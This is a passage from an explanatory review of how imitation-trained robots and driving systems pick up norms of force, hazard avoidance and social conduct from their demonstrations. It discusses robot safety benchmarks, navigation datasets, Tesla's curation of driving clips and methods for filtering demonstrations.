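Even the second policy made little use of force, because the readings are close to zero for most of an episode and the images are usually enough to predict the next action. Liu and colleagues therefore blurred the images at the start of training and gradually sharpened them, so that the network had to rely on force first. The success rate with unfamiliar objects rose to 87.5%. When the researchers knocked a lifted box out of the robot's arms, the policy trained this way picked up unfamiliar boxes again in 27 of 30 attempts, compared with 4 for the camera-only policy.

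In these comparisons, the improvement came from the policy's sensors and training method. It is unknown how much the operators' feedback contributed, because every policy learned from demonstrations collected with it. The study reports success but not force. The clearest sign of rough handling is that the camera-only policy smashed the dough it was supposed to roll, even though its demonstrators had felt the dough through the control arm.

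The kind of force reading also matters. Chen and colleagues found that policies given a simple signal for whether a finger was touching something did no better than policies using cameras alone, and sometimes did worse. The policies improved when they received the strength and direction of the force.

### Gentleness from the controller

Software between the operator and the robot can also reduce force. In *Force-Modulated Dexterity* (Yuan, Held and colleagues, 2026), operators controlled a robot hand with a glove that tracked their fingers. When the robot was picking up a playing card, the controller moved a finger back if its tip pressed on the table with more than 3 newtons. This reduced the share of time spent above the force limit from 13.0% to 5.9%, and the success rate stayed about the same. Making the whole hand softer also reduced excessive force, but success fell from 90.9% to 37.5%,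 so the controller had to yield in some directions and stay stiff in others.

Yuan and colleagues recorded both the operator's original command and the corrected one that reached the robot. A policy trained on the corrected commands lifted the card in 67% of 18 attempts, even with the correction switched off at run time. Training on the original commands and switching the correction on at run time produced no successful lifts. The controller created the gentler movements, and the policy learned them from the recordings. But a policy trained on demonstrations collected without any correction also succeeded in 56% of attempts, only two fewer lifts, and the researchers do not report how hard the policies pressed.

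In this case, engineers wrote the force limit into the controller. The demonstrations reflect both that choice and the operators' habits, and someone who examined only the corrected recordings could mistake the limit's effect for the operators' caution.

### Published limits for contact with people

Industrial safety rules set explicit force limits for robots that work beside people. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), an information sheet from the German Social Accident Insurance, lists values that the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 adopted. A robot that clamps a body part may press with up to 140 newtons on a hand or the chest, 130 on the skull and 65 on the face. For brief impacts, the limits double everywhere except on the skull and face. The sheet also says workplace layouts should generally rule out contact with the head.

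These limits are much higher than the forces that damaged objects in the experiments. The operators who crushed the bulb used 18.46 newtons, about an eighth of the limit for a hand, so a robot could stay within the limits and still crush a bulb.

The limits don't ensure gentle contact with people either. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* explains that the limits are based on research into the onset of pain and minor injury. The pressure limits are set at the third quartile of the pain thresholds measured in 100 people, so about three quarters of them began to feel pain at or below that pressure.

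Contact area also matters. If the robot applied 18.46 newtons through an edge with an area of 0.1 square centimetres, the force would be well within the force limit, but the pressure would be about 185 newtons per square centimetre, just below the hand's lowest pressure limit of 190. A recording that contains only force could not distinguish a padded finger from a sharp edge.

The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-2:2025, now contains the limits for both force and pressure, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company. The standard does not cover settings that the public or non-working adults can access (ISO, 2025), and the DGUV sheet does not cover household robots, so neither document sets a contact limit for a robot that clears a family's table.

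### What to sense and record

Operators need some indication of force while they work, though they don't necessarily have to feel it. Brouwer and colleagues showed the force on a screen, and *RUMI* used a small motor that locked the finger pads. The equipment can be cheap. The tactile-force gripper study describes a control device that costs under $100 and measures the operator's squeeze through two finger rings.

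The recording has to contain the force or enough information to reconstruct it. If it contains only the commanded and reached positions, a developer also needs the controller's stiffness to calculate the force, because the same gap between the two positions produces twice the force on a controller that is twice as stiff. A policy can therefore handle objects more roughly on a stiffer robot, even with the same training data and commands. Measured force avoids this ambiguity, but public datasets such as DROID have no field for it.

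The policy needs the force signal at run time that its demonstrators were reacting to. A fixed grip on a familiar object may be an exception, since a policy can learn a suitable command for each object it recognizes. Learned commands are less likely to work when objects shift, jam or differ from those in the demonstrations.

A test of gentleness also has to measure peak force and damage, preferably with unfamiliar fragile objects. Liu and colleagues tested soft fruit that was absent from training, but recorded only whether the robot succeeded. Brouwer and colleagues measured force on new arrangements of familiar objects. Neither experiment can show whether gentleness learned with one fragile object carries over to another.

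## Tests of how imitation-trained robots handle hazards

Risk is harder to record than force. A sensor can measure how hard an operator grips a glass, but when the operator steers around the glass, the recording shows only a slightly curved path, with no label marking it as caution. Operators also remove many hazards before recording. Someone preparing to demonstrate in a kitchen will probably move the glass away from the edge and ask a child to stand back, leaving a scene where almost any path is safe.

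When something goes wrong during a demonstration, developers often leave the episode out of training, as DROID's did with about 16,000 unsuccessful attempts. Mishaps that happen after the recording ends, such as an orange rolling off its plate, are also missing from the data.

Even when operators show caution, those moments make up little of the data. Suppose one episode in 50 has something fragile in the way, and going around it takes one second of a 17-second episode. Then one training step in 850 shows the detour. A policy that ignored fragile objects could predict the other 849 steps just as well.

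### Hazards of motion, meaning and instruction

Hazards of motion, such as collisions and spills, depend on where things are and how the robot moves. Demonstrations can show how to avoid some of these because operators steer around obstacles. Hazards of meaning involve ordinary movements. Handing a knife to a child takes much the same motion as handing over a spoon, so a policy that has learned the motion well can do either. Hazards of instruction arise when the robot is asked to do something harmful, such as pour bleach into a kettle. Operators would not normally record themselves doing this, and an ordinary dataset contains no examples of refusing.

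The safety benchmark *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) divides hazards similarly, grouping 13 categories under physical interaction, instructions and perception. It covers 66 simulated scenarios with five kinds of robot. Changing the layout or appearance of a scene reduced the policies' safety much more than ordinary changes of wording did. Harmful requests are a separate problem. Li and colleagues point out that a language backbone gives a robot commonsense knowledge but also makes it vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

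### Counting unsafe successes

In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 97 simulated tasks, each with a direct but unsafe solution and at least one safe one. In one task, the robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate while a bottle rests on the can. If the robot moves the can first, the bottle falls, but an ordinary success check tests only whether the can reached the plate.

The tested policies were π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two models that also predict future scenes, DreamZero and Cosmos3. All four controlled a simulated DROID robot without training on the benchmark's tasks. Each policy attempted each task 30 times. The software counted a violation if the robot moved the target before dealing with whatever rested on it or in it, touched or came too close to a protected object on the way, or left something unstable five seconds after finishing. People who judged 240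 videos of the runs agreed with 96% of the violations the software flagged, and the software caught 99% of the violations they saw.

| When the hazard arises | Tasks | Successful attempts | Successful and safe | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target moves | 27 | 30.5% | 3.8% | 87% |
| During the movement | 40 | 34.8% | 17.1% | 51% |
| After the task is done | 30 | 35.2% | 5.6% | 84% |
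| All tasks | 97 | 33.7% | 9.8% | 71% |

The policies did best on hazards that arose during the movement, perhaps because steering around an obstacle is the kind of caution demonstrations are most likely to contain. Clearing a bottle off a can before lifting the can is a separate action that few operators would have had a reason to demonstrate.

Every test task contains a hazard, so the 71% rate of unsafe successes would not apply to robots doing ordinary chores. Violation rates can also mislead when a policy rarely completes tasks. GR00T N1.7 had the lowest violation rate for hazards after the task, 39%, but it completed only 11% of all attempts, so it often never reached the point where it could leave something unstable.

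In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for unsafe behavior in existing benchmarks that have no added hazards. They re-scored 24 policies, most trained only by imitation, on LIBERO's tabletop tasks and in RoboCasa-365's simulated kitchens. They counted an attempt as unsafe if it broke any rule that applied to the task. The main limits were 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement for an object the robot should have left alone, and 15 degrees of tilt for an object it was carrying. Other rules covered slipping grasps, overloaded joints and the arm hitting itself.

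Fifteen of the policies succeeded in more than 90% of their LIBERO attempts, but 18% to 28% of their attempts were unsafe. In the kitchens, each policy broke a rule in 38% to 56% of its successes. The force limit is lenient, at more than ten times the grip force that crushed the light bulb in *RUMI*. The displacement limit is much stricter, since a nudge of 6 millimetres often does no harm.

Policies that succeeded more often were not necessarily safer. Among five kitchen policies tested on the same starting conditions, the success rate ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of safe attempts stayed between 49% and 52%. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate, and 46% of its successes were unsafe. Two of the fifteen high-scoring LIBERO policies had gone through reinforcement learning, and they were no safer than most of the policies trained by imitation.

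A count of violations also doesn't show how serious they are, so Fan and colleagues scored severity from 0 to 1. A contact of 300 newtons scores 0.5, and one of 400 or more scores 1. In the kitchens, π0 had the fewest unsafe successes of the nine policies, in 12% of its attempts, but the highest average severity. It also succeeded least often, so it had fewer successes that could be unsafe.

### How much comes from the demonstrations

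These violation rates do not measure the operators' tolerance for risk, because some of the unsafe behavior is probably clumsiness. In Fan and colleagues' tests, policies broke a rule in 58% of failed attempts and 22% of successful ones, so policies that lose control of a task also tend to hit things.

The tasks and the rules are another source of violations. Whichever policy controlled it, the robot broke a rule every time it successfully moved an object from a drawer to the counter. Either the task is nearly impossible to do within the rules' limits, or those limits are wrong for the task.

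Scoring the human demonstrations by the same rules would help separate these explanations. If operators nudged nearby objects in 20% of their episodes and the policy did so in 22%, the policy would probably have learned the habit from them. If operators almost never did, the problem would be in the training or the policy. A better test is to vary how safe the demonstrations are and see whether the policy's behavior changes too.

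### Testing safer demonstrations

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, ran this experiment with software that estimates damage in a simulator. Every object starts with a health of 100 and loses some whenever it suffers damage. At each moment, the mechanical damage is

$$d = \Lambda\,\max\left(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\; 0\right)$$

where $F_\parallel$ is the contact force in line with the object's acceleration, as in a collision, and $F_\perp$ is the rest, as when a gripper squeezes something. The threshold $E$ is the load the object can take unharmed, and $\Lambda$ sets how quickly damage builds up beyond it. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reflect how sensitive an object is to each kind of force, since a paper cup survives a fall better than a squeeze. Similar formulas cover heat and water.

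Operators demonstrated five tasks: putting a cereal box on a shelf of fragile objects, picking up an egg, pouring water near a laptop, adding a log to a lit fireplace and wiping a counter. They recorded 60 or 90 demonstrations of each task, half of them with a live on-screen health bar for each object, including objects out of view. The researchers trained small policies from scratch on different selections of the data. They called an attempt safe if it succeeded and every object's health stayed above 95.

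The policies trained without the damage information often completed the tasks but caused damage. When trained on all the data, the wiping policy succeeded every time, but only 35% of its attempts were safe. Policies were substantially safer across the five tasks when they were trained on demonstrations with the health bars, or on the full set after software had removed either the damaging episodes or only the steps leading up to the damage. On the shelf, the policy trained on filtered episodes more often steered the box towards a paper bag and away from the fragile objects.

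Balaji and colleagues also moved the shelving and pouring policies to a real robot arm, with ten attempts at each task. The policy trained without health bars toppled fragile objects or spilled water on the laptop in 75% of its attempts, and the policy trained on filtered episodes did so in 15%. Task completion was about the same, at 70% and 75%. This is the clearest evidence that a policy inherits the risks in its demonstrations. But the filtered episodes came from demonstrations both with and without health bars, while the other policy learned only from those without, so the experiment can't show how much filtering and health bars each contributed. With 20 attempts per policy, the percentages are also uncertain.

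The operators presumably didn't want to soak the laptop in either condition, but without the health bars they couldn't always tell that they were doing damage. The *RUMI* operators had the same problem without touch feedback. Showing operators what their movements do may therefore make demonstrations safer than finding more careful operators would.

Balaji and colleagues trained and tested each policy on the same task, varying only where the objects stood and how large they were. A policy that keeps water off a laptop might still pour it onto a phone. The experiment also did not change a VLA's training data. When the researchers tested GR00T as released, it opened a microwave door in 92% of attempts but did so without damage in only 4%.

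*HazardArena* (2026) tests semantic hazards by pairing each safe scene with an unsafe twin that requires similar movements. For instance, the robot might have to hand over a spoon in the safe scene and a knife in the unsafe one. Fine-tuning VLAs on only the safe tasks made them better at those tasks, but also more likely to carry out the hazardous ones. In *OopsieVerse*, the hazard was present during the demonstrations, so the recordings could show how to avoid it. The safe demonstrations in *HazardArena* contained no hazard, and the policies just became more skilled at movements that are dangerous in the twin scenes.

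*HazardArena* also reports that policies trained on data including refusals learned to respond to superficial patterns in the examples.

None of these experiments isolates demonstrations of recovery, such as an operator steadying a bottle after knocking it. Such examples should help limit compounding errors. But to show a recovery, an operator first has to create the dangerous situation, and a policy trained on the whole episode could also learn the mistake. Removing only the steps before the damage, as Balaji and colleagues did in one condition, may avoid this problem.

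### Training on an explicit cost

Some researchers write the hazard into the training objective instead of relying on demonstrations to show it. SafeVLA, a 2025 method unrelated to SafeVLA-Bench, uses constrained reinforcement learning. The policy collects a reward $r$ for progress on the task and a cost $c$ for hazards, and training looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

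where $d$ is a budget that the developer chooses. In practice, the policy trains on $r - \lambda c$, and the software raises $\lambda$ whenever the average cost exceeds the budget. The multiplier $\lambda$ therefore becomes whatever price on hazards is needed to meet the budget. The budget applies to the average, so individual attempts can still go badly wrong.

*SafeDojo* (2026) compares this approach with imitation on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with obstacles near the target. All the policies started from the same VLA, fine-tuned only on demonstrations without collisions. A safe success is a task completed without a collision. The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

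| Method | What it adds to the collision-free demonstrations | Success | Safe success | Successes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Nothing | 52.1% | 39.0% | 25% |
| PPO | Reward for the task | 54.1% | 39.9% | 26% |
| WMPO | Reward for the task, practiced in predicted video | 60.6% | 44.9% | 26% |
| SafeVLA | Reward and collision cost | 54.3% | 45.0% | 17% |
| SafeDojo | Reward and collision cost, practiced in predicted video | 64.5% | 53.3% | 17% |
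| AEGIS | A filter that corrects actions at run time | 32.4% | 28.5% | 12% |

Although none of its demonstrations contained a collision, the imitation-trained policy hit something in a quarter of its successful runs. Training with a task reward alone did not change that share, even when it increased the success rate. Adding a cost term reduced the share to about a sixth. SafeDojo outperformed SafeVLA because it completed more tasks, while the share of successes with a collision was about the same for both. The run-time filter had the lowest share but also prevented many successes.

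The cost may have helped partly because it drew on information missing from the demonstrations. SafeDojo trained its cost estimator and video model on 1,500 simulated recordings, half with collisions and half without, whereas flawless demonstrations contain no collisions to learn from. The benefit carried over to a second test, where the obstacles stood farther from the target but in the robot's path. There, 17% of the imitation policy's successes involved a collision, compared with 12% for SafeVLA and 13% for SafeDojo. This is a modest test of generalization, because the policies only had to avoid the same kind of hazard in a new position.

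*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) measured the hazard cost a robot accumulates per attempt in simulated homes. Its baseline had ordinary fine-tuning without a safety term, so it is not a pure imitation policy.

| Task | No safety term | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving to a location | 13.2 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Fetching an object | 14.1 | 8.98 | 5.50 |

SafeVLA lowered the robot's safety-violation score by 86% when the robot only had to drive, but by 36% when it also had to handle an object. ShieldVLA lowered the score by 61% in the harder task. ShieldVLA estimates whether the robot can still avoid a violation from its current position. If it can, the policy trains only on the task; otherwise, it trains only on getting back to safety. Of these methods, ShieldVLA comes closest to teaching recovery, which the policy learns through practice rather than from demonstrations.

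Safety labels can also be used to compare attempts, without an explicit cost function. Fan and colleagues had π0.5 make 1,600 attempts at one group of LIBERO tasks and formed 607 pairs of successful attempts with the same starting point, one safe and one unsafe. They then trained the policy to prefer the safe one, using the same kind of comparison that chat models learn from. Over three training runs, the share of safe attempts rose from 85.0% to 90.8% on average, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

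### Does the language backbone know better?

Most VLAs build on a model trained on text that includes many warnings about knives, hot drinks and small children. That knowledge could supply the risk norms that demonstrations lack. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test how much of this knowledge such models have. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduces the first benchmark, which covers the safety of what a robot is asked to do. The paper also uses models to write rules of conduct for robots, based on examples of undesirable situations.

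The next version, ASIMOV-2.0, draws on injury reports from US hospitals. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case, and the model must name the likely injury, judge its severity and say whether a proposed action would help. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury from text 92% of the time on average. The top models correctly judged an action's effect on the risk only 74% of the time. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also did much worse with video than with text.

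The models had even more trouble applying a robot's physical limits to a picture. They were given a limit, such as that the robot could not lift more than 20 kilograms, and had to point to objects it could safely handle. Depending on the model, 39% to 75% of responses included an object that broke the rule. Models did better when given more time to reason, and Jindal and colleagues improved the results further with training on written reasoning about such limits. All these models are several generations old, and current ones probably do better. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, Google DeepMind added a newer test, ASIMOV-Agentic, when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

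ASIMOV-2.0 evaluates the text a model produces or the points it marks, without a robot moving. *SafeStage* comes closer to testing whether knowledge of a hazard affects movement, because it also gave the policies instructions that described the danger. In the coffee-can task, the longer instruction explained that the can was supporting the bottle and that the robot should move the bottle first. This explanation should have helped if the policies had failed only because they hadn't detected the hazard.

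Across all tasks, however, safe successes fell from 9.8% to 5.9% of attempts, and successes of any kind fell from 33.7% to 22.0%. A general reminder to be safe left safe successes almost unchanged, at 10.1%. The specific warnings reduced hazards after the task from 52% of attempts to 46%, but violations during the movement rose from 68% to 78%.

The long instructions may have disrupted the policies generally, since ordinary success dropped too. Robot datasets mostly pair movements with short commands, so the training data probably contained few warnings paired with examples of someone heeding them. The backbone may well have represented the warning correctly while the action expert had never learned how to act on it. But *SafeStage* did not prompt the backbones to identify dangers, and ASIMOV-2.0 tested much larger chat models. Smaller models generally scored lower on ASIMOV-2.0, so some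 robot backbones may also be poor at recognizing danger.

A robot can be trained to act on a model's judgement of danger. Tayal and Nambi had a vision-language model examine images from the robot's practice runs and rate dangers such as how close the nearest obstacle was and whether the robot was heading towards it. Their system, ShieldVLA, learned to judge danger from these ratings and did not need the rating model afterwards. Using the ratings instead of a simple collision signal raised a small wheeled robot's rate of safe success from 31% to 54%, but also raised its hazard cost from 2.8 to 6.9 per attempt. In the fetching task, the ratings lowered hazard cost but led to fewer safe successes.

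A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and have a separate vision-language model check its actions at run time. *HazardArena* tested such a safety layer and found that the robot could still carry out a hazardous task if the checking model failed to recognize the hazard.

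## Navigation and driving data chosen to show good conduct

Most of the demonstrations described so far were meant to teach tasks, and the norms they conveyed were unplanned. Some developers have instead collected or selected recordings because the people in them behaved well around others. The main examples involve cars and robots that move among pedestrians.

### Steering robots politely through crowds

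For *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) had four people steer two robots, a four-legged Spot and a wheeled Jackal, by joystick around the University of Texas at Austin. The 138 recorded trips total 8.7 hours and 25 miles, and the robots moved at no more than 2 metres per second. The team drove at busy times, on sidewalks and roads and inside buildings, and near the football stadium on two game days.

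Two of the four demonstrators were the paper's first two authors. All four walked about two metres behind the robot and did not explicitly interact with the crowd. The paper describes no written rules about how much room to leave or who should go first, so "socially compliant" meant whatever these four people considered polite. Pedestrians could also see someone following the robot, and some may have made room for that person.

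The researchers labeled each trip with the social situations it contained, from a list of 12. The most common were moving with the flow of traffic (74 labels), using a sidewalk (57) and passing people in conversation (38). Blind corners and crossing a queue had only six each. Because the labels describe situations and not norms, a developer could use them to find the trips that crossed a queue, but not the ones in which the operator waited for a gap.

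The demonstrators' driving styles differed. Karnan and colleagues trained a network on 12 trips by two of them along the same road, then tested it on four other trips. From ten seconds of sensor readings and joystick commands, it identified the right driver 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that there is more than one polite way to drive, though with so few trips, the network may partly have recognized the crowds on a particular day.

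They then trained a policy by behavior cloning. Its inputs included the route suggested by move_base, a standard planner that steers around people as it would any other obstacle. Fourteen people met a Spot robot indoors, once standing in its path and once walking towards it, and rated it from 1 to 5. The cloned policy averaged 4.39 for being considerate, compared with 2.86 for move_base. For how safe people felt, the averages were 4.71 and 2.89.

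This is good evidence that imitation produced a more polite robot than a planner not designed to be polite. It is weaker evidence that the robot learned its demonstrators' particular manners, since any policy that gave people more room might have scored well. A more direct test would be to train a separate policy on each of the two demonstrators and check whether the network could still tell them apart.

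### How often a standard planner already does the same

Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, asked how much a robot needs demonstrations for this. They treated the human's path as the correct one and measured how far a planner's path strayed from it over the next 10 metres. Their measure is the Hausdorff distance:

$$d = \max\left\{\max_{P^D}\min_{P}\|P^D-P\|,\;\; \max_{P}\min_{P^D}\|P-P^D\|\right\}$$

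Here $P$ runs over the points of the planned path and $P^D$ over those of the demonstrated path. The distance $d$ is the farthest that any point on either path lies from the other path. A plan counts as socially compliant if $d$ is below a small threshold.

In more than 80% of the SCAND situations, move_base stayed within a metre of the human's path. It did better than three planners that explicitly take people into account. In roughly 5% of situations, the planners strayed by more than 3 metres. Many of the 50 such situations examined required social judgement. In one, the robot had to approach a waiting line carefully and expect people to make room.

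By this measure, only a minority of the recordings show manners that a standard planner lacks. But the measure compares only the shapes of the paths. A robot that followed the human's route would score perfectly even if it moved at twice the speed or never paused to let anyone pass. The tolerance of a metre is also generous, since a metre can be the difference between keeping a comfortable distance and brushing someone's sleeve. However, as Raj and colleagues acknowledge, a robot that strays from the demonstration isn't necessarily rude.

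The researchers also staged new encounters in a laboratory. Behavior cloning had matched people better than move_base on held-out SCAND trips, but its paths were much worse in the lab, while move_base's were as good as before. The researchers therefore built a hybrid that uses move_base by default and switches to a cloned policy only when a classifier predicts that move_base is likely to stray from what a person would do. On the real robots, they added a fixed rule that returns control to move_base whenever the robot gets too close to an obstacle.

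People on two campuses then rated all three systems, with ten participants for each kind of encounter. Higher scores are better.

| Robot and encounter | move_base | Behavior cloning | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackal, head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | 4.04 |
| Jackal, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | 4.06 |
| Jackal, narrow doorway | 4.08 | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Spot, head-on | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Spot, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
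| Spot, narrow doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.82 |

In most of the Jackal runs, the cloned policy either failed to reach its goal or needed a person to step in to prevent a collision. In the head-on encounter with the Spot, people rated it slightly below move_base, although Karnan and colleagues had found a large advantage for imitation in a similar test. The two tests used different policies and questions, so their results don't strictly conflict, but they suggest that the earlier advantage may not hold widely.

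### Manners in another city

Karnan and colleagues warn that data from one Texan city may reflect local customs, such as keeping to the right and overtaking on the left. A robot trained on such data could move to its right when it meets a pedestrian who is used to keeping left, and the two would block each other. The laboratory test by Raj and colleagues varied the situations but not the local customs, so it can't show how a policy would perform where customs differ.

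Existing data make this hard to study. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) concludes that real-world datasets lack scale and diversity of social interactions. It recommends training at scale in simulation and using real demonstrations to add social awareness.

### Choosing the drivers worth copying

Car companies can collect far more demonstrations, because customers produce them whenever they drive. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, originally followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, describes the switch to imitating human drivers (quoted in Greenspun, 2023). In it, a Tesla engineer explains that the company used only clips in which people had handled a situation well, so the network would not simply become an average driver. Human labelers graded the clips, and Musk told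 them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

Unlike the SCAND demonstrators, who were trying to set an example while they drove, Tesla's customers were simply driving, and the labelers looked for good examples afterwards. Choosing examples afterwards avoids the exaggeration that can occur when people know that something is learning from them, but it requires a lot of recordings. According to the biography, the network did not work well until it had trained on at least a million clips.

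In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, says that cars constantly face small dilemmas, such as whether to enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. He argues that training on human data gives the cars values aligned with those of people, and he expects the same approach to extend to Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot.

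### The stop-sign problem

Stop signs show the difficulty with that view, because the law requires a full stop but drivers often roll through them. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a livestream in which Musk and Elluswamy tested a new version of the software. Musk said it contained no line of code to make the car halt at a stop sign. At one intersection, the car slowed down but drove over the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people stopped in the data Tesla had analyzed. Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

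The 0.5% is Tesla's own figure and depends on what the company counts as a stop. If the figure is right, a policy that reproduced common practice would come to a full stop once in 200 approaches. To make full stops half of the training examples, a developer would have to weight each one 199 times as heavily as a rolling stop.

Keeping only the full stops might not solve the problem either. Many of those drivers presumably stopped because another car was crossing, so a network could learn to stop for traffic and keep rolling when the road is clear. Similarly, filtering DROID for fast episodes may have selected fast situations more than fast habits. The developer would need examples of people stopping at empty intersections. These are rare, but a company with millions of cars can probably find enough.

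Tesla had already run into the same conflict with a feature that engineers had written deliberately. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a "rolling stop" function, released in October 2020, that let cars pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. It worked only if the driver had enabled it, visibility was good, the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. After two meetings with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with a software update. The company knew of no related crashes, and Musk wrote that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022).

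A bystander could not distinguish the programmed rolling stop from the learned one. The programmed version had written conditions that the regulator could discuss with Tesla, and engineers could switch it off. The learned version has no written conditions and depends on whatever the recorded drivers responded to, and Tesla had to change the training to suppress it.

A larger recall in February 2023 covered 362,758 cars, and Fortune (2023) reports that failing to stop completely was one of the reasons. The recall came six months before Musk demonstrated the version trained by imitation, so it provides little evidence about learned habits.

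### What graders let through

Selecting examples also requires people to decide which faults matter. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* summarizes a Business Insider investigation based on interviews with 17 current and former Tesla labelers. Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs* quotes a passage in which seven workers say that Tesla sometimes took a relaxed view of traffic rules. Some were told to ignore signs that banned U-turns or turning on red. One thought the aim was to train the car to drive like a human rather than like a robot following rules. The same workers could receive clips from several countries in one batch and had to keep track of each country's rules.

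Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former labelers and a former Tesla engineer. Five employees said clips regularly showed the software speeding, and that engineers and managers treated this as a low priority. One said cars regularly exceeded speed limits by 20 to 30 miles per hour after Tesla introduced a more aggressive setting called "Mad Max". Tesla did not respond to Reuters' questions. The speeding can't be attributed to imitation alone, because Tesla also chose to offer an aggressive setting.

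Other violations may come from failures of perception rather than learned norms. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) concerns allegations that Full Self-Driving ran red lights, entered opposing lanes and used turn-only lanes to go straight. A car may run a red light because it learned to or because it failed to detect the light. For each crash, the regulator therefore asks what the system perceived and which movements it planned.

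The Reuters investigation is also relevant to whether selected examples carry over to new places. Before Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin, staff filmed the service area for months and labelers annotated its signs, lights and difficult situations. One former employee said the company had trained the car for particular streets and that the car couldn't "get creative outside of that". This suggests that Tesla did not rely solely on examples of good driving from elsewhere. It doesn't show that good conduct failed to generalize, because much of the work taught the car to recognize local features.

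### Common practice, rules and exemplars

Drivers commonly roll through an empty intersection, though the written rule is to stop. A five-star driver might do either, since a passenger who wants a smooth ride may give full marks to someone who rolls through carefully. The ratings also come only from passengers, not from people outside the car, such as a cyclist waiting at the corner. The robot studies asked the people outside the machine, who might well answer differently.

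Demonstrations of common practice cover many situations that no rule mentions, such as a puddle or a waiting line, but they also include illegal habits. Rules are easier to inspect and change, but too few exist to specify polite behavior in a crowd. By choosing good demonstrations, a developer can improve on the average driver without writing everything down. The standard then depends on the graders. Filtering acts as a reward, so training pushes the policy towards whatever they approve, and speeding stays in the data if they overlook it.

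Raj and colleagues' robots combined two of these standards, using examples for social judgement and a fixed rule near obstacles. Tesla reportedly did something similar at stop signs, but taught the rule through training. In both cases, someone has to decide which standard takes priority when they conflict. More examples of ordinary driving would not settle this for stop signs, because most would show people rolling through them.

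### Why manipulation is harder

Driving recordings reflect how a person really drives, because the driver sits in the car and feels it brake. Teleoperation recordings also reflect the control equipment, so even a million hours of them might not show how people behave at a kitchen table.

Graders can also judge driving from video, because speed, distance and stopping are visible, while grip force usually isn't. Tolerances differ too, since straying a metre from the demonstrated path may be acceptable on a sidewalk, but millimetres matter when a gripper touches an object.

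Kitchens also have nothing like traffic law. A developer can use signs and speed limits to see where ordinary drivers depart from the official standard, but few written rules cover how firmly to hold a cup or how close a knife can come to someone's hand.

Finally, Tesla can discard most of its recordings and still have enough data. By contrast, if only one in 200 of DROID's 76,000 successful episodes showed the desired conduct, a developer who kept just those would have about 380, spread over many different tasks.

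## Experiments that filter demonstrations

DROID contains 76,000 successful episodes, too many to judge one by one, so researchers have written software that ranks demonstrations and keeps the best. The developer picks the standard for the ranking, such as task success or similarity to a few good examples. Filtering acts as a reward, so the policy is trained towards that standard.

Operator success is a weak standard for filtering demonstrations, since most training sets contain only successes. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of an operator who picks up a spoon by the edge of its head. This works for the operator, but the spoon may slip when a robot copies the grip.

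Human ratings of skill can also mislead. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) took RoboMimic demonstrations with quality labels and removed the lowest-rated ones first. On two of three tasks, policies trained on the remaining data did worse.

### How CUPID scores a demonstration

CUPID keeps the demonstrations that contribute most to the trained policy's success. The developer trains a policy on all the data, then runs it on the task 100 times in simulation or 25 times on a real robot. Each run $\tau$ receives a return $R(\tau)$ of 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails.

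The software then estimates how each recorded action affected each action the robot took. Giving one recorded action slightly more weight in training would shift the network a little, making some of the robot's actions more likely and others less likely. An influence function estimates this effect without retraining:

$$I = -\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^\top\, C^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(s,a)$$

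Here $(s,a)$ is a recorded situation and action, $(s',a')$ is a situation and action from the robot's own attempt, $\ell$ is the training loss, and $C$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. A positive $I$ means extra weight on the recorded action would make the robot's action more likely.

The score of a whole demonstration $\xi$ adds up these effects and multiplies them by the outcome:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi} I\right]$$

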